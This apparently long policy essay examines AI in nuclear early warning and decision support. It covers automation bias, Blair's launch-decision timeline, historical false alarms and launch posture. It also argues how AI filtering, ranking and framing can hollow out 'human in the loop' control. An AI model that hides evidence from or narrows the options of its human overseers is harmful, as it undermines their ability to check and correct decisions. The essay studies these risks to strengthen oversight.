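Showing uncertainty can change behaviour without improving it. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told their adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so following the label could not make a cadet more accurate. Labels can therefore influence officers, which is useful when the labels are reliable but dangerous otherwise.

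Another approach is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft surveys did this, and their participants followed wrong advice far less often than those in Skitka's simulator. However, the tasks were too different for a fair comparison, and neither survey had a group that saw the advice first. The approach is still promising because it preserves an independent opinion, at least briefly. It would also record how often officers change correct answers to wrong ones, which a warning centre could use to measure its own automation bias.

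Crews could not do this for thousands of tracks a month, because the filter is meant to spare them that work. They could do it for the few alerts that might lead to a conference, if there is time. The method does not help when the filter screens out a real missile.

Warning centres could also plant simulated errors in the machine's output to see whether crews catch them. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect this to keep crews watchful. The centres would have to keep these tests strictly separate from live warnings, because the false alarm of 1979 began when a training scenario appeared on operational displays.

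### A program that argues against the alarm

Sankaran proposes a program that would look for evidence that a nuclear alert is false and present it to decision-makers. He argues that existing software mainly helps with too much information and too little time, but does little for leaders who fear starting a nuclear war by mistake. The program would search beyond the sensor data and recommend restraint if it found good grounds for it. He reports no test of the program.

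The idea addresses a real weakness, because someone who sees only the evidence that an attack is under way has little to weigh against it. But the program would be useful only if it rarely explained away real attacks. Suppose it finds a convincing innocent explanation for 99% of false alarms, but also for 90% of real attacks. Finding one would reduce the odds of an attack by only about 9%, while failing to find one would raise them tenfold. A tool meant to calm a crisis could therefore provide the strongest evidence that an attack was under way.

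If the program could find innocent explanations for only 10% of real attacks, finding one would reduce the odds of a real attack about tenfold, which would be very useful. But developers could measure that percentage only on simulated attacks. Sankaran suggests training the program on past false alerts and warning-system failures. Brzezinski's seven false alarms and the four of 1979 and 1980 make only eleven American cases, and a model trained on these alone could classify every case correctly by labeling all warnings false.

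A more modest program could check for specific known causes of false alarms. It could check whether an exercise was running, whether the missile count differed between command centres, and whether the satellites and radars themselves had detected anything. Officers could confirm each answer, and the program would not need to estimate the overall chance of an attack. It would have to run on separate equipment and take its data directly from the sensors, or a fault in the warning computers could make its answers wrong too.

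Officers might also trust the second program too much. A crew under pressure could accept its harmless explanation for an alarm without checking, especially if the program had been right about every earlier alarm. An enemy who knew which faults the program looked for could try to imitate one during a real attack.

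## Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Crews and leaders need time to check a machine's output. Supporters of AI in nuclear warning say faster analysis will give them more time, while critics expect it to make people decide sooner. The dispute is over a few minutes, most of which can be accounted for.

### The timeline of a warned attack

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, describes a hypothetical Russian missile attack on the United States minute by minute. In this scenario, the president orders a response in time for American land-based missiles to leave their silos before Russian warheads arrive.

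| Step | Minutes after launch | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews report their confidence in the threat | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Officers notify the president and call advisers | 4 to 9 | 5 |
| Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | 9 to 10 | 1 |
| **The president decides** | **10 to 17** | **7** |
| The president proves his or her identity and the Pentagon sends the order | 17 to 20 | 3 |
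| Launch crews check the order and prepare the missiles | 20 to 22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 |
| The first Russian warheads explode | 27 to 30 | |

Everything except the president's decision takes 20 minutes, which leaves seven minutes to decide. Better software would mainly speed up the crews' first assessment, which takes three minutes. Cutting that to one minute would be a large improvement, and it would give the president nine minutes to decide.

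But the extra time would come before radar confirmation, when the evidence is weakest. Ground radars pick up the missiles only between the 10th and 15th minutes, so the president would have two to seven minutes after confirmation with or without the new software.

*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's 2016 timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the president two to three minutes at best to decide. Lewis may be counting only the time after officers have ruled out a false alarm, which would fit the low end of Blair's range. According to The Japan Times (2017), Blair had earlier told a reporter that the president would have at most 10 minutes. NTI also gives a figure of 18 to 28 minutes, but this covers both warning and decision.

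The next table adds two minutes to each estimate of decision time. Its last two rows cover hypothetical attacks with shorter flight times, on the assumption that the other steps still take 20 minutes.

| Estimate or case | Time to decide | With two minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 2 to 3 minutes | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Blair, first explosion after 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| The Japan Times, quoting Blair | up to 10 minutes | up to 12 minutes |
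| First explosion after 20 minutes | none | 2 minutes |
| First explosion after 15 minutes | none (5 minutes short) | none (3 minutes short) |

An extra two minutes would roughly double Lewis's figure but add less than a third to Blair's. If the attack took only 15 minutes, at the low end of Hays's range, the missiles could not all leave their silos in time even if the president decided instantly. Officers would have to shorten or skip other steps. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection until they hit, so there would be no warning data to analyse.

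### The case that AI gives leaders more time

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that AI could find patterns in warning data faster than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and calm a crisis. Leaders could benefit from earlier detection, quicker rejection of false alarms, or longer consultation.

Earlier detection helps least once missiles are in flight, because satellites already detect them in about a minute. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, concludes that even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". It makes an exception for an attack aimed at the president. A few more minutes could allow the president to escape, which would ease the pressure to order a strike before being killed.

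Detecting preparations for a launch could save much more time. If analysts notice them a day early, officials can gather advisers and review options before any missile is launched. Chambers and colleagues admit that analysts might read too much into signs of preparation, but they consider the risk manageable because the signs would prompt planning, not a strike. Their view is reasonable as long as the planning stays hidden and the government does not also put its forces on alert.

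Of the ways faster analysis might give leaders more time, quick rejection of false alarms has the best historical support. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a case from January 1978. The commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting official how it worked, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

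A program that recognised the training data could have cancelled that alarm much sooner, perhaps before it left the radar site. This would have spared leaders an unnecessary decision, though it would not have given them more time to decide in a real attack. Chambers and colleagues likewise suggest that the United States could prioritise reducing false alarms over gaining a little more warning time.

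The value of longer consultation depends on who is on the call. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. An extra two minutes might let one or two more of them take part. But Chambers and colleagues found that most of the likely participants had little experience of the process. Regular exercises and a crisis handbook, neither of which needs AI, could improve the discussion more than two extra minutes would.

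US Strategic Command's stated aim is ambiguous. Hays reports that in 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Faster analysis alone would give people more time to think, but they may gain none if the command also expects them to decide faster.

### The case that AI gives leaders less time

Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that AI working at higher speed could make it harder for commanders to control events. He also worries that it will tempt them to act with confidence when caution would be wiser. Messmer sees potential benefits but also warns that people may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong result.

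Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads Strategic Command, made a similar point about other countries' AI in August 2026. He said adversaries could use it to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*. The command therefore expects its own AI to help its decisions and its rivals' AI to leave less time for them.

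In the worst version of this argument, country A shortens its analysis by two minutes, country B finds out, and B attacks first. Several things would have to happen between B's discovery and its attack, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A's analysis could plausibly get faster, since software sped up targeting work in the war with Iran, but there are no published measurements of such a speedup in nuclear warning.

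**A's procedures use up the time saved.** Officers might spend the two minutes on more data or further checks. Officials said the faster pace of strikes in Iran left less time for checks. The comparison is imperfect because staff can add targets to a bombing campaign, whereas a warning crew does not choose how many alarms it gets. A good check of the sensors would also be a worthwhile use of the two minutes, even though the president would gain no time from it.

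Faster analysis might make A's leaders feel they should act sooner, but this is mostly conjecture. The pressure for speed is older than AI. NTI quotes the retired general Michael Hayden saying that the American system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. But Chambers and colleagues report that officials had made the conference scripts more conversational and less like an interrogation. In Blair's timeline, the flight time of the Russian missiles sets the deadline, and A's software does not change that flight time.

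**B believes that A will act faster.** B cannot measure A's decision time, so it has to guess, and such guesses have been wrong before. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union built its procedures around retaliation but never tried to explain them to Washington. American officials saw new Soviet missiles as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first. Correll's warning shows that commanders already make assumptions about what AI will do for their rivals.

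**B prepares to act faster too.** The precedents involve faster weapons rather than faster analysis. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The history suggested that firing on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine-launched missiles that might hit American silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote options for firing on warning into the war plans.

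The claim that B attacks first is the weakest step, because it depends on what A has become faster at. If A can launch its silo missiles sooner after a warning, B's attack will hit more empty silos, so B has less reason to attack. If A can find B's mobile launchers faster, B may have more reason to use them early, for fear of losing them. But the same software may speed up both warning and targeting, and B may be unable to tell which A has improved.

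There is no agreed way to combine these steps into an estimate of overall risk. RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The most famous case of a leader supposedly having minutes to decide took place in Russia. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and was much larger than any launched from the site before. A Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it.

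Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar's operators. They reported an unidentified missile to a duty general, who sent the alert to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. One reason for the alert may have been fear that a single missile could explode high above the ground and disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Blair said in an interview for PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that the Russian military took any unidentified launch from those waters seriously because American missile submarines sometimes patrolled there.

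The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to speak with his defence minister and generals as they followed the rocket. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects later accounts of the incident. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that he believed senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch.

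Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He reports that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases. He also reports some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Yeltsin's statement is first-hand evidence, but he had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons.

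Other Russian accounts fall between these two. Nikolai Sokov, a former diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly never reached the launch crews, and that officials returned to normal within minutes. Good evidence supports the radar detection and the alarm, but not the claim that Yeltsin came close to ordering a strike. Podvig rated the danger at about 3 out of 10.

Faster processing of the radar data might have shown sooner that the rocket was heading away from Russia. But the radar had detected a real rocket, and its operators did not have Norway's notice of the launch. A simple program that checked each detected launch against announced ones could have helped more than a better classifier, if someone had entered the notice.

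Podvig argues that even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, Russian procedures made a launch very unlikely. At that point, Yeltsin and his commanders could at most have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to pass through the system but does not launch anything. The normal procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

### Why launch posture matters

A country's launch posture is its plan for when to respond to a nuclear attack. Under launch on warning, leaders order a strike based on sensor data alone. Under launch under attack, as Podvig uses the term, they wait for the first explosions but respond while other missiles are still arriving. American officials often use the same term for a launch before any warhead has landed. A country that rides out an attack absorbs it and responds afterwards.

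| Posture | Evidence when leaders give the order | Value of saving two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Sensor data | Large: 7 minutes become 9 in Blair's timeline |
| Launch under attack | Sensor data and the first explosions | Some, but leaders no longer depend on the sensors alone |
| Riding out | Explosions and reports of the damage | Small: about 1% of a three-hour discussion |

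The Soviet Union chose to ride out an attack before retaliating, after a high-level commission studied the question in the late 1960s. Its radars could not detect missiles early enough for a reliable launch on warning, and Podvig writes that adding satellites would have made little difference. Soviet planners also accepted heavy losses, with one document assuming that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

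Waiting is also dangerous, because an attack might kill the leaders or cut their communications. The Soviet Union therefore built reserve command posts and several ways to send a launch order. In the early 1980s it also began moving towards launch under attack, and strengthened its silos so that missiles could launch after nearby silos had been hit.

Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has mentioned a response to reliable data on a missile launch, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of other weapons from air and space. Podvig thinks these statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia's basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

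The United States keeps the option of launching before its missiles are destroyed, but Chambers and colleagues describe a long-standing policy of not relying on it. The short deadline applies mainly to land-based missiles, which cannot move. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin launching only after 35 to 40 minutes, when Russian warheads have already exploded, and bombers fire 8 to 12 hours after the attack begins. A president who waited would probably lose many silo missiles but could still retaliate with submarines at sea.

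Chambers and colleagues also consider a surprise attack on all American forces much less likely than limited nuclear use in a regional war. After limited use, the president would have hours or days to respond. Quickly finding out what the weapon had hit and why the other side had used it could help a great deal, but processing missile tracks two minutes faster would make little difference.

### Changing the posture or improving the analysis

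Chambers and colleagues oppose calls from Blair and other critics for the United States to give up launch on warning. They argue that the option makes a first strike less attractive, since an attacker cannot count on finding the missiles in their silos. They also cite a 2010 review of physical measures that would delay a launch, in which the Pentagon warned that such measures could tempt an adversary to strike in a crisis before American missiles were ready again.

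The disagreement depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well: the chance of launching on a false warning, and the chance that giving up the option to launch on warning would invite an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that once every ten years a false warning persuades officers to tell the president that an attack is probable, and that the president would launch in one such case in 1,000. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 10,000 a year.

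- If two more minutes halved the president's chance of error, the risk would fall to 1 in 20,000 a year.
- If better analysis stopped nine out of ten of these false warnings, it would fall to 1 in 100,000.
- If the president never launched on sensor data alone, this particular risk would disappear.

If a mistaken war and a deliberate one are equally bad, giving up the option reduces the overall danger only if it raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by less than 1 in 10,000. Once better software has removed most false warnings, that limit drops to 1 in 100,000, which weakens the case for giving up the option. But governments could easily overestimate the improvement, because tests provide little evidence about rare errors, especially those that affect several sensors at once.

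The United States could also reduce the pressure to launch on warning without giving up the option. It could send more submarines to sea in a crisis, or make its communications robust enough that the president can trust an order to get through after an attack. The Obama administration considered mobile land-based missiles for the same reason but decided against them. Chambers and colleagues favour stronger forces and communications, though they note that mobile missiles would be costly and politically difficult. A president could also decide privately not to launch on warning while leaving public policy unclear, but rivals might find out.

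If a country has submarines that can survive an attack, its leaders can wait before deciding how to respond, which can give them hours instead of minutes. No improvement in missile tracking can add that much time, though better analysis can still prevent false alarms under any posture. A country whose few missiles might not survive has a harder choice, because it has the most to gain from two extra minutes but is also the most likely to act on a false warning.

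## Which analytic steps already settle part of the decision

However long leaders have to decide, they choose from the options that software and staff give them. Suppose planners could draw up 200 workable responses to an attack. Software keeps 20 of them, officers narrow these to three, and the president picks one. The president makes the final decision, but software and officers have already ruled out 197 of the 200 options.

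Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that a head of state's choice to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process involving many connected systems. People often portray it as a single dramatic decision.

### From collection to execution

The table divides this process into ten functions and shows how much control people keep at each.

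| Function | What people can still see | What they can check | What they can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Data from the places the sensors covered | Gaps in coverage, if someone records them | They can redirect a sensor, but not recover what it missed |
| Filtering | The items that passed | Rejected items, if the system stores and shows them | They can restore an item, if they know to look for it |
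| Classifying | A label, perhaps with a score | The measurements behind the label | They can relabel the item |
| Fusing | One combined picture | Each sensor's own data, if they still have access | They can separate wrongly joined tracks |
| Assessing | A judgment on whether an attack is under way | The evidence for it, within minutes | They can withdraw it, though forces may already be on alert |
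| Forecasting | A probability or a set of scenarios | The indicators, over days or weeks | They can revise it, though a rival may have noticed the preparations |
| Generating options | The options on the list | Whether each would work | They can ask for others, if there is time |
| Recommending | A preferred option and the reasons for it | The reasons, and the case for the alternatives | They can reject it |
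| Deciding | The briefing and the advisers' views | Whatever the advisers can answer in time | They can cancel an order until the weapons leave |
| Executing | A coded order | Whether the order is authentic | They can call back bombers, but not ballistic missiles |

Filtering starts to remove evidence from people's view near the beginning of the process. Errors in filtering attract less attention because the people they affect may never learn of them. Public debate concentrates on the end of the process, where mistakes become irreversible and their consequences are obvious.

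The real process is less orderly than the table shows. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each supplies data to the others. For example, an assessment that an attack is likely can lead officers to point more sensors at the suspected launch area.

Forecasting also affects what people look for. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, recommends using AI to track signs of conflict and to list possible outcomes immediately after a shock, and describes this as especially valuable for regions that intelligence services usually neglect. But those regions also have few specialists who would notice if the list left out an important outcome.

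Software already does part of the work at several of these steps. Saltini and colleagues list programs that assess threats, report the readiness of nuclear forces, show leaders their options and the likely consequences, and compose launch messages once a person has decided. If their list is right, deciding is one of the few steps in which software plays no part. Their evidence for the options software is thin, since they cite the web page of a Pentagon group on physical security.

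### Where to draw the line

American officers usually set the limit on AI at the launch order. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara promised at a conference that a human would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and "that human will be the president". General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, said that AI could inform leaders but must never make the decision for them. Several governments have made similar promises. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls these promises a step in the right direction but asks for much more.

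This line is easy to understand, identifies who is responsible, and rules out the most dangerous use of AI without ruling out useful ones. Shanahan considers a ban on automated launch relatively easy to write. But a president who acted on a false warning and approved the only option on the screen would fully comply with such a ban.

Another speaker at the conference, Major General Ty Neuman, argued that people have to stay in the loop because corrupted data would make AI's output unreliable. This is a good reason to want a check, but a person who sees only the output cannot tell that the data are corrupt. They would need a second source of data, which a rule about the launch order does not provide.

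A stricter rule would keep AI from recommending what to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes such a rule in one of four future scenarios written for a workshop of more than 60 officials and specialists. In that scenario, AI helps with warning and decision support, but states forbid it to change or recommend lists of nuclear targets. The institute offers the scenario for discussion and does not propose the rule itself. The rule is close to the view of participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, who rated planning, targeting and decision support as higher-risk uses.

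The best argument for this line is that a recommendation is hard to ignore. People tend to stay close to the first answer they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. A background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop adds the democratic argument that Congress confirms or promotes many of the officials who advise the president but has no such check on a program.

However, it is hard to say where a recommendation begins. A program that ranks three options has recommended the first, whether or not it uses the word. People also may not defer to AI advice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) reports that participants in its study, which included interviews and a tabletop exercise, markedly discounted information from AI decision support tools. Players in an exercise do not face real missiles, so they may behave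 differently in a crisis. They were also able to discount the advice only because they knew it came from AI, and people often do not know when AI has filtered or fused the information they see.

In *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (Arms Control Association, 2024), Klare and Liang place the boundary earlier, between attack assessment and command. They recommend keeping early warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, with a person carrying the results from one to the other. This gap, which they call a firebreak, would prevent a software error from spreading automatically into the command system, where it might trigger preparations for a launch.

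A barrier is justified here because an assessment can settle much of the question of whether to respond. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that Russia's nuclear doctrine refers to several such findings, including data on missile launches and a judgment of how serious a conventional threat is. Once analysts report that such a condition has been met, a leader who wants to wait has to argue against the state's own published policy.

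A person can carry a false assessment across the firebreak as easily as a true one, so its value depends on what that person can find out independently. In Blair's timeline, crews have three minutes to report their confidence in a warning. An officer who spends those minutes copying a result from one screen to another delays the process without checking the result. The rule also places no limit on filtering or fusion before that point.

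The last position judges steps by what people can verify, regardless of what the steps are called. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that people must be able to judge whether a system's reading of its data is true, form a considered view of its advice, and foresee the effects of following it. Otherwise, a person's approval is a "procedural façade of control". The great advantage of this position over the other three is that it covers hidden filters as well as explicit recommendations.

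A strict requirement that people check the software's output themselves would rule out much of the warning system, including the old rule-based software, because nobody can recalculate a missile's path by hand in three minutes. Checking can also use up the time that software is supposed to save. If a program finishes two minutes sooner but a proper check of its output takes three, leaders have one minute less to decide. Amoroso and colleagues think this could happen in nuclear warning, though they give no measurements.

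These problems are smaller if crews can check an output without repeating the calculation. In 1979, officers ruled out an attack by checking the sensors directly, without needing to understand why the displays showed one. A crew can check an output if it has an independent way to detect errors, and it needs to do this only for the few alerts that might lead to a conference.

The test from the Federation of American Scientists' workshop is similar: outputs are of lower concern if people can validate them and are not under time pressure. Many outputs in nuclear warning meet only one of these conditions:

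- A radar report on a possible missile arrives under great time pressure, but officers can compare it with satellite data.
- A forecast that a rival will attack next spring leaves months for discussion, but nobody can validate it before spring.

The forecast is probably safer than its lack of validation suggests, as long as officials spend those months looking for other evidence. It is much more dangerous if they use it to put forces on alert the same day. So how much time people have depends on what they do with an output as well as on the step that produced it.

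A state could adopt more than one of these lines. A ban on automated launch sets a minimum that outsiders can understand, and a standard based on what people can check helps engineers and commanders decide how to build the steps before launch.

### AI that leaders do not know about

All four lines assume that someone knows where AI is in use, but Shanahan doubts that leaders will. He argues that AI in conventional weapons, sensors, intelligence systems and networks could create "false confidence" in what leaders are told, even if the nuclear system itself contains no AI.

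Suppose a model that searches satellite pictures labels a truck as a missile launcher. A language model connects the supposed launcher with a report that a missile unit has left its garrison, and a forecasting program treats the movement as preparation for an attack. If each step is independently right 90% of the time, and the conclusion is right only when all three steps are, the conclusion is right 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each program passes on its result without the uncertainty, the briefing will present the conclusion as fact.

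None of the three programs in this example needs to belong to the nuclear command system, so a review of that system could miss them all. The Institute for Security and Technology described a similar worry in another of its scenarios, in which states had kept AI out of decisions, targeting and high-level intelligence packages, but some observers feared that it had entered through the filtering of intelligence.

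Shanahan writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but that its use in neighbouring systems is "all but certain". The first claim seems too strong. He quotes Cotton telling Congress that Strategic Command will use AI to speed up decision-making, and the Federation of American Scientists' workshop found that older forms of AI were already in the warning system. The claim is more convincing if it covers only newer AI that would take part in the decision itself.

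He wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would be an improvement, but a note that AI contributed would not help a president identify which of the three steps is weak. If nearly every assessment carried this note, people would probably stop noticing it. A record of each claim's source and uncertainty would be more useful, at least to staff with time to read it.

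### Three questions and four cases

Three questions help to show how much a step settles in advance:

- Does it remove something from human view?
- Does it set the default, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes?
- Can someone check it in time to change the outcome?

An analytic step settles the most about the decision when it hides something, determines what happens next and leaves no time for a check. The table applies these criteria to four cases.

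| Case | Removes something from view? | Sets the default? | Can someone check it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter hides a track | Yes | Yes: nobody responds to the track | Only if another sensor detects the missile |
| A threshold convenes a conference | No, if the crew still sees tracks below it | Yes: it determines whether senior officers meet | Yes for a false alarm, but less easily for a missed one |
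| A leader sees one confidence figure | Yes: the sources and any disagreement | Sometimes, if people link a figure to an action | Only if staff can see what went into it |
| A leader sees a ranked list of options | Yes: the options left out | Usually, because the top option is the easiest to accept | Partly for the options listed, hardly for the rest |

The Space Force and its contractor describe differently what their filter will show crews, so it may or may not hide tracks from them. A filter that hid 80% of 6,500 tracks a month would hide about seven an hour. Officers could review all the hidden tracks, but then the filter would save no work. Reviewing a random one in 20 would help them estimate the filter's error rate, but any particular missile among them would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

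A better remedy would be for the software to return a hidden track to the crew's screen, with a warning, if another sensor, such as a radar, detected an object where the track should be. Some tracks would still be hidden, but the crew would have a chance to correct the filter's worst mistakes in time.

In the American system, officers convene a conference after an alert. A more automated system could place the calls itself. Its designers might let a duty officer cancel the calls within a minute, or require the officer to approve them. If the officer is overwhelmed and does nothing, the conference goes ahead under the first arrangement but not under the second.

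Letting the conference go ahead is probably safer, because it brings in more people who can discover a mistake, as happened in 1979. But forces may go on alert, and officers who have joined many false conferences may take the next one less seriously. The safe default for a launch order is to withhold it, because no later step can correct a mistaken launch.

People also choose the threshold, but they may do so years before the crisis it will apply to, without knowing what that crisis will be. A setting that works well on quiet days may trigger repeated conferences during a regional war. Someone on duty needs the authority to change it, and there needs to be a record of who changed it and why.

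A president who sees only a single figure for the probability that an attack is under way cannot tell whether the sources behind it agree. Suppose three sources contribute equally to the estimate. The average is 70% if all three put the probability at 70%, but also if two put it at 95% and the third at 20%. In the first case, all the sources are fairly unsure, and more data of any kind would help. In the second, officers should urgently find out why one source differs from the others.

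Wording and colour can influence a leader in the same way. The background papers for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop compare a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both messages could describe the same observation, but the second adds a claim about intent. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe how the screen in front of Stanislav Petrov in 1983 flashed the word "launch" while a siren sounded. The display gave him a conclusion, and he had to find his own reasons to doubt it.

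A single figure would be less of a problem if it came with the range of estimates, the sources that disagreed and the time of the next expected radar report. A briefer could add all of this in two sentences.

The order of a ranked target list depends on which factors the program counts. Klare and Liang worry that software for planning conventional strikes could give too little weight to escalation, and so propose attacks on sites that also serve an enemy's nuclear command. Suppose such a program scores targets only by military value, giving a radar station 90 points and an airfield 80. The radar station also warns of nuclear attack, so a careful planner would deduct 30 points for the risk that the enemy mistakes the strike for the start of a nuclear war. That would leave the station with 60 points, below the airfield. Without the deduction, the station ranks first, and someone reading the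 list can't tell that the escalation risk was left out.

Faster planning could also give a leader more choice. Cotton said that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. A president who has seven minutes to decide and dislikes all three options could then get a fourth in time. The danger is losing the staff arguments that would have exposed a bad option during those two hours. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that AI in analysis, planning and decision support could raise or lower nuclear risk depending on how, by whom and for what purpose it is used. Using AI to answer a president's questions seems safer than using it to choose which options the president hears about.

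### Why "human in the loop" is not enough

A human in the loop is a person who must act before a process can continue. All four cases meet this definition because a president still has to order any launch. The definition doesn't cover what that person knows, how long they have to decide, or whether they could realistically say no.

The phrase once covered more than the final decision. Klare and Liang quote a description of its historical meaning, in which people also verified and analysed information from the command system and dealt with technical problems. Countries now disagree about what it means. Su and colleagues report that some may equate human control with a human in the loop, while others may accept a human "on the loop", who supervises a process and can step in. They also find that states have not fully explained which actions that inform a nuclear decision must stay with people.

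Israel's bombing of Gaza is a non-nuclear example of how little scrutiny human approval can involve. Amoroso and colleagues draw on investigations by +972 Magazine, which relied on anonymous sources. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by the AI system Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, including marking people who had only a loose connection to militant groups or none. If these accounts are accurate, a human was in the loop for every strike, but the main check would not have revealed most of these errors.

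Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, explain in *Losing the Loop* how AI can partly determine a decision without any change in formal authority, by ranking, framing and narrowing the information before a person engages with it. The second part of the essay sets out five levels of autonomy. At the second level, AI orders the options and a person is still the main decision-maker, but the framing has already begun to affect how that person understands the situation. Annett and Giordano say that early military systems have shown this effect, but they cite no study.

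They define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output. This is a much better test than whether a human is in the loop. But they also count "upstream design authority", or control over how engineers build the system, as involvement. By that standard, a commander who approved a filter's threshold five years ago would count as involved if the filter hid a missile today. Their proposal to require human checks at set points of escalation is stronger, provided that the people checking can see more than the system's output.

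Human oversight does not remove the risk of over-trust or distrust, as an article in War on the Rocks notes. A person who accepts every alert, or rejects every one, is still in the loop.

The phrase still helps rule out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but it does not help an engineer decide whether a filter should hide tracks, or a commander decide what the president should see first.

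### Human staffs also filter and frame

Defenders of AI can reply that no leader has ever seen the raw evidence. Crews dismiss thousands of tracks a month, and analysts leave most reports out of a briefing. When Odom telephoned Brzezinski in 1979, he reportedly gave him a missile count rather than radar records. Su and colleagues note that American military staffs nominate, vet and select nuclear targets long before a president considers them. In India, an executive council advises the political council, which alone can authorise nuclear use.

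The reply is largely right. Shanahan concedes that some effects of AI may not differ much from what happened before AI. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that AI could offset human bias. An officer who privately decides that a report is too doubtful to pass on has hidden it, set the default and left nobody a chance to check. Judged by the three questions, that officer is as much a problem as a filter that hides a track, and may leave less of a record.

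The fair comparison for AI is therefore with the staff and software that now do the same job, not with an imaginary leader who sees everything. Neither side is better in every respect. A president who asks a general why an option is missing may learn that two officers objected to it, whereas a language model can answer fluently without giving the real reason. Copies of one model at four command centres will also usually make the same mistake, while different officers tend to make different ones.

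Software has the advantage that it can keep a complete log of what it rejected, and engineers can rerun it on the same data with one factor changed. Commanders could compare a program with a staff team by giving both the same exercise data, including a few important facts that weaken the case for an attack, and counting how many of those facts each left out of the president's briefing.

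## What governments have promised about human control

"Human in the loop" is also the main phrase in the best-known government pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. Other governments have used different wording. Some pledges cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the analysis before it.

### The American sentence of 2022

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review addresses human control in one sentence, in a paragraph about unintended escalation. It commits the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start and end the use of nuclear weapons. General Anthony J. Cotton repeated the commitment almost word for word to a Senate subcommittee two months after a new administration took office (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, 2025).

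"Executing" covers the steps after the president decides, such as sending the order and launching the missiles. "Informing" could cover far more, because a president could hardly decide without the radars, satellites and intelligence sources that provide warning and attack assessment. Cotton divides NC3 into Detect, Decide and Direct, and includes these sources in Detect. On a plain reading, the pledge therefore applies to most of the process from the sensors onwards.

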